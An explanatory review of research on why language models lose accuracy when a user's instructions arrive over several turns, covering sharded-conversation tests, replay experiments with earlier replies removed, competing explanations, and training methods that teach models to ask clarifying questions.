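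Since much of the loss comes from bad runs, Laban and Hayashi advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. The user can ask the assistant to combine all the requirements into one instruction, and the user can then paste that instruction into a new chat. This makes a SHARDED conversation close to CONCAT.

### Two turns are enough

Real users rarely give their requirements one at a time, so the test may have been too harsh. To check, the researchers took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into between one and seven pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became less reliable when an instruction was split into just two pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two.

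The paper concludes that the number of pieces makes little difference after that. This holds for GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability stayed between 53 and 65 from three pieces onward, but GPT-4o's rose further, to 71 with eight pieces. These instructions were also more complex than most in the main test, which had three to five shards. Splitting a short request into two parts may therefore hurt performance less than this experiment suggests.

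### Attempts to close the gap

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token, so lowering it should make the model more consistent. Lowering it reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3 when the whole instruction came in one message. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 when both the assistant and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. Even at that setting, the models' output varies slightly from run to run, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

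Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3's score fell by 36% and DeepSeek-R1's by 39%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of other models, which gave the models more chances to make assumptions.

The researchers also tested two ways of repeating what the user had already said. In SNOWBALL, each message repeats all the earlier shards before adding a new one. In RECAP, the user tells the model at the end that its answers were wrong and lists every shard again. The table shows the average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

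| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

RECAP recovers about half of the loss, but in real use there is no way to tell which message will be the last. By the end of a RECAP conversation, the model has the same list as in CONCAT, yet it scores far lower (GPT-4o scores 90.9 in CONCAT). The earlier conversation evidently lowers performance even after the model has the full list.

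Encouraging the model to ask questions helped least. The researchers told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score rose by only one point, with a gain of seven points in Python and a loss of six in tool calls.

### Four patterns in the failed conversations

Laban and Hayashi then searched the conversations for behaviour that went with low scores.

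The first was answering too early. In Python and maths, models scored 31 on average when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, they nearly always tried to answer straight away. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of waiting. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so if the researchers measured timing against each conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always count as late, even on the second of five shards.

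Each new version of an answer also tended to be longer than the last, apparently because models added to their earlier attempts without removing the assumptions in them. The final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when models had the whole instruction from the start.

A third pattern appeared in the summaries, where the user supplied a few more documents each turn and the model cited its sources. After eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. Laban and Hayashi call this a neglect of middle turns. An even split would be about 12.5% per turn, so the first turn got roughly an even share, and the clearest tendency was to favour the most recent documents.

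Finally, longer replies went with worse results. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain this. In Python, the fifth of runs with the shortest replies averaged 55, while the fifth with the longest averaged 43. Tool calls were the only task where the shortest replies did worst. These are all correlations, and a model that is already confused may write more. Why conversation worsens results, and whether preference training is to blame, are separate questions.

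### Does the test exaggerate the problem?

Laban and Hayashi describe their experiment as a "stress test" and expect losses with real users to be larger. Simulated users never lose patience, misunderstand a term or forget to mention something important. The scoring also favours the model in sharded conversations. The model gets up to five attempts at the snowball problem instead of one, and a lucky guess on the second turn earns full marks and ends the conversation.

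Other rules make the test harder than an ordinary chat. If an assistant asks three good questions at once, a person can answer all three, but the simulator reveals only one shard. The simulator also rarely says that an answer is wrong. If the model prematurely answers three hours, the simulator moves on to the melting snowballs, and the model has to work out that its answer no longer holds. Liu and colleagues expect provisional answers to fail in this situation, because the user doesn't correct them. Once the simulator has run out of shards, the model gets one more reply, and if it uses that reply to ask a question, it has no further chance to answer.

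It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. The test gives good evidence that, under controlled conditions, models handle instructions badly when they arrive over several turns, but the 39% figure does not estimate how often ordinary conversations fail.

### Newer models

The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR in April 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praise its experimental design and mention concerns that the models it tested are dated, but consider its conclusions still relevant to the best models. Others can check this with *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's published code for the test.

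Laban's team had already repeated the test in February on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* on the technology news site The Decoder. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lost just 16% there in the original test. The Decoder describes the rerun as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% came from comparing SHARDED with FULL. Compared with CONCAT, the original loss would be about 36%, so the progress may be smaller than it looks.

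A larger study suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. They used 750 questions that each required facts from several documents. One was about a series whose creator also voices a certain cartoon character. They cut the questions into shards and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

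Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with the latest message alone. The worst-hit search method lost 21%. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase Laban and Hayashi found. The loss may be smaller because the answers here are short, often a single name or date, so a model has less earlier work to revise than in a program or a database query, although the models and the scoring also differ.

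Handa and Azad used the same three conditions to locate the losses. For some search methods, much of the loss already appeared in CONCAT, because the conversational wording made the right documents harder to find. For others, the system found the right documents during the conversation but the model failed to combine them, a problem that better searching doesn't solve. The method with the best scores on complete questions also lost the most points in conversation. Repeating the earlier clues nearly closed the gap, but only for some search methods.

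### When users change their minds

In all these tests the user wants the same thing from beginning to end and merely takes time to say it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added users who change what they want. Their simulated users can do three things:

- reveal a detail, such as being vegan after asking for a restaurant in New York;
- revise a detail, such as moving the search from New York to Brooklyn;
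- switch to a related task, such as booking a table at the restaurant.

Each conversation was built backwards from an existing benchmark problem. By the last turn, the user's request always matches the original problem exactly, so the original answer key still works. Only the final answer counts, which removes the advantage of several attempts.

They tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.5. With two changes of each type, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths. The next table breaks down its results on all four tasks by type of change, with each type occurring twice.

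| User's behaviour | School maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT 5.5 scored only three points lower on maths problems when the details were revealed gradually. Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost 26 points on problems from the same collection in the original sharded test. The comparison is not exact, because the new conversations are shorter and hold back only two details, but it suggests that the simplest form of the problem has become much less serious for strong models. The problem persists on harder tasks. In search, GPT 5.5 scored 19 points lower when details were revealed gradually, oddly a larger drop than with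 all three changes together. The search test has 100 problems and the software test only 50, so small differences in those columns mean little.

Switching tasks hurt performance most in maths and database queries. Conversations with switches contain outdated numbers and goals that the single-message version leaves out, so part of the loss comes from the model's difficulty in ignoring them. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals but 82% after two switches, so the model sometimes loses track of a switched goal before it tries to solve the problem.

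Reminders also helped here. When GPT 5.5 received a correct summary of the user's current wishes at every turn, its score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. A real assistant would have to write that summary itself and might get it wrong.

Some of the largest drops should be interpreted with caution. On software repair, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored 72%, 84% and 56% on the original tasks, but all scored zero when the requests changed along the way. GPT 5.1, at least, ran out of the 100 tool calls allowed per turn, having used most of them to look through files instead of editing or testing them. Tack and colleagues allowed two other models 200 calls because those models hit the limit more readily, and the score of one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, didn't fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points under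 the normal limit.

The simulated users in this study mostly follow a script, so asking a clarifying question doesn't help the model. The results therefore measure how well models follow instructions as a user gives them, and a model that asks good questions might do better in practice. Neither this study nor the one on document search includes GPT-6 Astra.

### Real patients' follow-up questions

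Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, used real patients' questions instead of simulated users. They collected conversations from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients, and tested five models on 238 of these conversations. The models answered each patient's questions in order, with their own earlier answers in view. GPT-4o then marked each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong by comparing it with the physician's.

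GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions, 64.3 on the first follow-ups and 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3. These drops are not clear evidence of the multi-turn gap in real life, because the later questions differ from the opening ones and nobody tested them in single-message form.

Munnangi and Savage tested whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline across turns by replacing their earlier answers with the physicians'. If those mistakes were the cause, scores should have risen. Instead, GPT-5's score on the second follow-up fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by 3.6 points on the same question. The researchers conclude that most of the decline across turns comes from follow-up questions being harder. However, the physicians' answers were about 60 words long, compared with nearly 400 for GPT-5's. If GPT-5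 imitated their brevity, it might have left out safety advice that the marking scheme required, which could explain part of its drop.

Errors did tend to come in runs. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 39% of the time after another wrong answer, but only 6% of the time after a correct one. This may reflect the failure to recover that Laban and Hayashi describe, or it may arise because some patients' problems are harder than others. A difficult case would produce several wrong answers in a row even if each mistake had no effect on the next.

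## Do multi-turn failures come from preference training or from something deeper?

If a model does worse when instructions arrive in pieces, preference training may have taught it to answer too soon. Researchers have proposed at least four other explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Preference training taught the model to answer in haste | The same model loses less in sharded conversations before preference training than after it |
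| The model's own earlier replies mislead it | Removing those replies, while keeping the user's messages, restores the score |
| The model makes poor use of long contexts | Losses grow with length, and swapping earlier replies for equally long filler doesn't help |
| Reinforcement learning on one-shot problems taught the model not to revise | Models with more of this training lose more |
| The user never gave the needed information | Nothing helps unless the model asks |

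More than one of these explanations can be true. Preference training might make a model guess early, and the guess might then mislead it for the rest of the conversation. So evidence that a model's earlier replies harm its later ones doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. But it suggests a separate weakness, that the model fails to drop a guess once the user has contradicted it.

### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

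In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded sharded conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, on the six tasks that Laban and Hayashi had used. They then replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again.

Removing the models' replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting the instruction in pieces had lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so removing the replies recovered about a seventh of the average loss.

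That small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores for calls to software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for Python functions fell by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Earlier replies can contain useful work, such as a nearly finished program, and the replacement deletes it along with the mistakes. The 0.027 is therefore the net effect of deleting both, and the harm from bad replies alone could be much larger.

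Some of the rescues could be luck, because the model got a second attempt. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations that had gone badly for one model, Qwen3-14B. Replacing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 more than regenerating the last reply alone did.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a larger recovery on 107 database problems. GPT-5.4 mini solved 56.1% of them in ordinary sharded conversations and 69.2% when the researchers left out its earlier replies, which is more than the 63.6% it solved with all the shards in one message. But leaving out replies only works when the user's messages contain the whole task. In a simulated telecom helpdesk, where the results of the assistant's checks appear only in its own turns, three models that had solved 68% to 79% of cases solved none when those turns were left out.

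### How many replies do harm?

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, and replaced one of its replies at a time. After each replacement, the model regenerated all its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score.

This figure overstates how decisive single replies are, because each conversation offered about six chances for an improvement and results vary between runs even when nothing is changed. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs. In an average conversation, replacing a reply helped at 32% of the positions, made no difference at 58% and did harm at 11%. In the 40 Qwen conversations, replacing one reply raised the score by 0.085 more than regenerating the later replies without the edit, so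 a real effect remains after allowing for chance. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on how much it mattered.

The database study found a similar pattern within replies. It removed 111 passages one at a time from 30 conversations and ran the last turn repeatedly with and without each passage. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to accuracy. But 16 of the removals raised or lowered it by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance.

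### Patching an old answer

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an earlier reply causing a mistake in a later one. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when it couldn't see the earlier reply. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in real conversations, and another model judged that 14.3% of them carried over something harmful from earlier replies.

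In many such cases the user has already said what is wrong. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a memo polished for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the tone it chose for the board.

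Researchers tested whether the order of information matters by giving two Gemini 2.5 models the same facts in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For the smaller Flash model, success fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. The models may have held on to assumptions they made early, but there are other possible explanations, such as a tendency to weigh the latest message most heavily. In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. This suggests that models usually revise their old answer when they should start over.

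Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, call this tendency "contextual inertia". They had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous reply. The similarity was usually high, and about equally high whether the final answer was right or wrong. A right answer should resemble a good earlier reply, so only the similarity in failed conversations is evidence of a fault.

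GPT-4o also traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. That share is probably too high for conversations in general, because Chen and colleagues included only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once. This excluded most problems that were simply too hard.

An assistant's earlier replies can also mislead a model that is only reviewing the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a system in which a second copy of the model, the analyser, lists what the user wants before the assistant answers. When the analyser based its list on the user's messages alone, the assistant solved 80% of a small set of difficult maths problems. When the analyser could also read the assistant's replies, the figure fell to 40%, below the 60% the assistant solved with no list. The paper reports that telling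 the analyser to ignore those replies didn't fix this.

Errors can lead to more errors in much simpler tasks too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models working through long chains of lookups and additions made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and showing them less of their history helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models in that study were no less prone to this effect, but letting models reason before each answer removed it. Reasoning did not protect o3 or DeepSeek-R1 in the sharded test, perhaps because a model can recheck a sum more easily than an assumption about what the user wants.

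### Is the conversation simply too long?

The content of the assistant's old replies, rather than their length, lowered scores. Li and colleagues compared a short replacement for these replies with a long one, which repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original. On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. Matching the number of words doesn't exactly match the number of tokens, but the difference of 0.001 suggests that length had little effect.

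Huang and colleagues ran a similar check, replacing old replies with unrelated Wikipedia text or random code. All 96 harmful carry-overs they retested disappeared. This is weaker evidence, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the conversation, and the test didn't measure whether the new replies were good.

*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) sorted a model's errors by cause and found that forgetting accounted for a larger share in longer conversations. Failure to recall something relevant, such as an order number from an early message, accounted for 23.5% of errors in 8-turn conversations and 35.9% in 32-turn ones. Even at 32 turns, a slightly larger share (38.8%) came from replies in which the model recalled the right information but still went wrong. Most sharded conversations have only three to eight turns, so forgetting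 is unlikely to explain most of their losses.

### Training on one-shot problems

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually allows one attempt per problem. It is single-turn training but not preference training, because a program scores the answers and nobody compares them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* that this training makes models repeat themselves.

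They told models to try again after each wrong answer and measured what share of the answers were new. The share was lower after this training in every model they compared. It fell from 57.6% to 51.7% in one 7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a different algorithm. Their own trained model gave the same wrong answer five times on about 70% of the problems it failed.

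Their explanation is that the training concentrates probability on a few answers. If *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, two independent attempts match with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 .$$

A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will repeat itself in at least 81% of pairs of attempts, unless it learns from the feedback.

"Try again" contains no new information, however, whereas each message in a sharded conversation adds some. The sharded results also don't fit this explanation well, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models in that test with the most training of this kind, lost about as much performance as the others. Training on one-shot problems may make models get lost in conversation more, but they get lost without it too.

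### Do users leave too much out?

In *Intent Mismatch*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who defended provisional answers as a rational strategy, trace the failures to a gap between what users say and what they mean. They divide the assistant's job into working out the user's intent *I* from the conversation *C*, and producing a response *R* that carries it out:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I \underbrace{P(R\mid I)}_{\text{execution}}\;\underbrace{P(I\mid C)}_{\text{inference}}$$

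If a model identifies the right intent 60% of the time, completes the task in 90% of those cases, and always fails otherwise, it will succeed in 54% of conversations. Better execution can raise that to at most 60%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that there is also a limit to how often a model can infer the right intent, because users omit details and different people mean different things by the same words. The model therefore assumes that each user wants what an average user would want. The researchers conclude that neither a larger model nor better training can remove this limit.

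They are right about the early turns. A model told only that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight can't account for his snowballs melting. But by the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has supplied every piece, and models given those same pieces in one message do almost as well as with the original instruction. Missing information therefore can't explain a wrong last answer. The paper itself says that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

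As evidence for a fixed limit, the paper says that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance in the sharded test. This appears to be a misreading. Laban and Hayashi's results table gives each model's sharded score as a percentage of its score with the full instruction, but the caption calls these figures "performance drops". GPT-4.1's figure of 61.8 means that it kept 61.8% of its performance and lost 38.2%. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also treats such figures as the share of performance that models keep. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, the losses were between 36% and 47%.

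Their remedy is a mediator, a language model placed between the user and the assistant. It works in three steps:

1. Another model compares failed sharded conversations with complete versions of the same instructions, using five examples per task, and writes general rules for interpreting users.
2. The mediator reads these rules and the current conversation, and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request.
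3. The assistant answers the rewritten request.

The table shows average scores on four tasks. For GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, it uses the average calculated from the task scores, which is slightly lower than the 92.7 printed in the paper.

| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
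| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered more than half the loss for each model. A memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, which is further evidence that forgetting is not the main problem.

This success counts against the paper's own theory. The mediator works from the same conversation as the assistant, plus rules that contain no facts about the problem. Rewriting can't supply information the user never gave, so the information must already have been in the conversation. Under one of the rules printed in the paper, the mediator must take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. So part of the gain may come from the same source as in the "Acknowledged" experiment, although the mediator also gathers the user's scattered details into one request.

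*Found in Conversation* (2026) also closes much of the gap through training, using self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. So the claim that training can't close the gap is wrong for sharded tests. It is more plausible for conversations with real users, who may never mention an important detail unless the assistant asks.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have run the sharded test on the pretrained, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model. The replay experiments used finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training made the models answer early or stick to their answers. The 2023 experiment with DPO checkpoints followed a model through training, but it counted questions and acknowledgements rather than completed tasks.

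Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *TurnWise*. They took a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained it further with DPO on single-turn preference data only. A judge model compared its replies to requests at the end of a conversation with its replies to the same requests given alone. The replies from the conversation won 30.1% of the time before DPO and 35.0% after it, where 50% would mean that the conversation did no harm. Single-turn preference training thus slightly reduced the gap, the opposite of what the critics would predict.

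However, that result provides little evidence about haste. Every request in the test was complete in itself, and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies, so the model had no premature answers of its own to lead it into later errors.

Another study, by contrast, suggests that further training can worsen multi-turn performance, but it doesn't clearly implicate preference training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) further trained a finished Llama assistant and tested it on the two-turn questions of MT-Bench. The drop in score from the first turn to the second was 1.04 points out of 10 before this training, 1.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.48 after DPO. The paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to commit to its first answer, but supervised fine-tuning increased the drop almost as much. Fine-tuning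 data may be as heavily single-turn as preference data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that 95.5% of the examples in Tulu, a large public fine-tuning dataset, contain only one exchange.

Researchers could already run the full comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, taken before and after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Coopshift* (2026) compared pretrained, fine-tuned and further-trained versions of seven model families on cooperation games. Its design would also work for sharded tasks.

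Each version would get the same instructions whole, split into a list in one message, and split across several turns. The pretrained model would need a few sample conversations in its prompt to act as an assistant, so every version should get the same samples. Because the versions differ in ability, the researchers would measure each one's drop from its own score with the whole instructions. If preference training causes the failures, the drop should be larger for the preference-trained version than for the fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model's score drops just as much, the cause predates fine-tuning.

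Swapping earlier replies between versions would then distinguish answering too early from failing to revise. If the preference-trained model does badly with its own earlier replies but well with the fine-tuned model's, its early answers are the problem. If it does worse than the fine-tuned model even when both start from identical replies, preference training has made it less likely to revise. To tie either effect specifically to single-turn labels, researchers would also have to vary how much of the conversation the raters judge.

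## Does judging a question by what follows it teach models to ask?

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they never see the outcome, one remedy is to show it to them. Zhang and colleagues kept preference training and changed only the labels. For their double-turn preferences, they score an assistant's first reply by how many users it satisfies in the end, as in the football example.

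### From simulated replies to preference pairs

The method starts from requests that several people have answered independently. It treats each distinct answer as a user who wanted that answer, and then works as follows:

1. A fine-tuned model writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another model writes one direct answer.
2. A user simulator replies to each candidate question once per user, knowing which answer that user expects.
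3. A separate model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
4. The program scores each candidate by the share of users who get the answer they expected.
5. It turns the scores into pairs of preferred and rejected replies. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
6. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

With *k* users, where user *i* expects the answer *y*ᵢ, a question *q* and a direct answer *ŷ* score

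$$s(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i], \qquad s(\hat y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y=y_i],$$

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the final answer that user *i* gets after replying to *q*. If there is only one expected answer, a correct direct answer scores 1 and wins any tie. But if the direct answer is wrong and a question leads to the right one, the labels favour the question, even though the request was clear. So they reward asking when it helps this particular model, which is not quite the same as when the request is ambiguous.

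### Comparing two kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues started with the pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They fine-tuned each model on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then ran DPO on questions that people had typed into Google. They tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 788 of which had a single answer.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained models that always ask a question, using the same pairs of candidate questions but different labels. For the single-turn labels, Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, scored each question without access to what followed it. Both versions therefore had preference training, and any difference between them comes from how the researchers made the labels.

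The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. A system that gives only one answer, a correct one, to a question with four expected answers scores 40.

| Training | Assistant turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
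| Always asks, single-turn labels | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, fine-tuning only | 1.12–1.43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn labels | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-turn labels. Since all these models always ask, the gain comes from asking better questions, not from asking more often. Letting the direct-answer model give several answers barely changed its scores, so it didn't close the gap.

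The double-turn labels look further ahead than the single-turn labels, but they also depend on the correct answers, which Starling didn't have. A fairer test would give a judge the expected answers but show it nothing that follows the question. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each question by how probable the expected answers became after the user's reply. This method beat the single-turn labels in Llama 3 and Gemma but fell 1.1 points short of them in Llama 2, so looking ahead doesn't guarantee a better result.

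### Why did clear questions improve most?

The gain from double-turn labels was larger on questions with one answer than on ambiguous ones. It was 7.3 points versus 2.5 for Llama 2, 6.7 versus 5.0 for Llama 3, and 6.8 versus 2.9 for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the question is unambiguous.

A less welcome explanation is that the simulated user gives hints. It knows the expected answer, while a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't. In one training example, a user asks whether the Red Army or the White Army won, and the assistant asks whether they mean the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. The simulated user who expects "the Red Army" says they mean the war, while the one who expects "the white army" says they mean a battle. Both replies point towards an answer that a real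 user would not yet have. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but that filter doesn't catch these hints. Training on the outcome would then reward questions that draw out hints as well as questions that resolve an ambiguity.

Some of AmbigQA's ambiguities are also far-fetched. For example, annotators marked a question about when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb as ambiguous, with the answers "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m."

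### Learning when to ask

In another experiment, the models could either ask for clarification or answer. Llama 2 asked on 12% of questions before training with double-turn labels and 56% after. The share rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. The method can therefore teach models to ask more, but the experiment didn't test single-turn labels, so it can't show that they would have taught less.

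Zhang and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the model answered when the question was clear and it would get the answer right, and asked a clarifying question otherwise. On this measure, the double-turn models were about 3 points more accurate on average than the best alternative for each base model. For Llama 3 and Gemma, the best alternative was choosing at random. The double-turn models scored 61.9% with Llama 2, 59.2% with Llama 3 and 64.1% with Gemma, while choosing at random but asking equally often scored 55.4%, 55.6% and 60.0%. The models' choices matched the human labels of ambiguity only about 54% of the time, two or three points better than chance.

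The models that choose whether to ask or answer also wrote weaker questions or answers than the models that always do one or the other. Sending a random 56% of the test questions to the Llama 2 model that always asks, and the rest to the one that always answers, would give an average score of about 27.7, compared with 24.3 for the model that chooses, with the same number of turns. By the same calculation, random mixing also scores higher for Llama 3 and Gemma.

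Even the always-asking results rely on two models, one to write the question and another to use the reply. When Zhang and colleagues combined them into a single model, as a real assistant would need, scores fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

The setting was also narrow. Answers were a few words long, so the program could check them by exact match. The assistant could ask only once, and had to start its question with "Clarifying Question:" so that the program would recognise it. An essay or a travel plan has no single correct version to match, so using the method for such tasks would require another way to score outcomes.

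### Treating asking and answering as actions

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method developed at Google, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). ACT learns from a small set of existing conversations and treats each assistant turn as one of two actions, clarifying or answering.

The first phase builds preference pairs in which the preferred reply is the assistant's actual turn in the dataset. Another model, Gemini Ultra, writes the rejected reply, which takes the opposite action. In one example, a user asks for "information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft". The preferred reply asks what information the user wants, and the rejected one is a database query based on a guess.

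The second phase updates these pairs as training proceeds:

1. The current model writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it asks or answers.
2. If that is the wrong action, the reply replaces the rejected one in the pair.
3. If it is the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. If the answer is good enough, the whole exchange replaces the preferred reply. Otherwise it replaces the rejected one.
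5. DPO updates the model on the new pair.

Suppose the model asks about the airports and the user wants the average number of passengers, but the model then writes a query for the maximum. The whole exchange becomes the rejected example, even though the question was sensible. ACT scores the question and the model's use of the reply together, so the rejection doesn't show which one was wrong.

### What ACT improved

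Chen, Sun and colleagues tested ACT on three tasks. PACIFIC contains questions about company accounts, with tables and text to consult, and Abg-CoQA contains questions about short passages. They built the third, AmbigSQL, by having Gemini Ultra remove details from clear requests for database queries.

They trained Zephyr 7B on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each task. The next table compares ACT with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same conversations. The score for choosing an action is the average of the F1 scores for asking and answering. The score for the final answer measures word and number overlap on PACIFIC, similarity of meaning on Abg-CoQA, and the share of queries that return the right result on AmbigSQL.

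| Task | Conversations | Action, SFT | Action, ACT | Answer, SFT | Answer, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 50 | 69.0 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| PACIFIC | 100 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| PACIFIC | 250 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | 50 | 44.6 | 52.3 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| Abg-CoQA | 100 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Abg-CoQA | 250 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| AmbigSQL | 50 | 77.4 | 80.7 | 21.9 | 43.6 |
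| AmbigSQL | 100 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| AmbigSQL | 250 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 52.3 |

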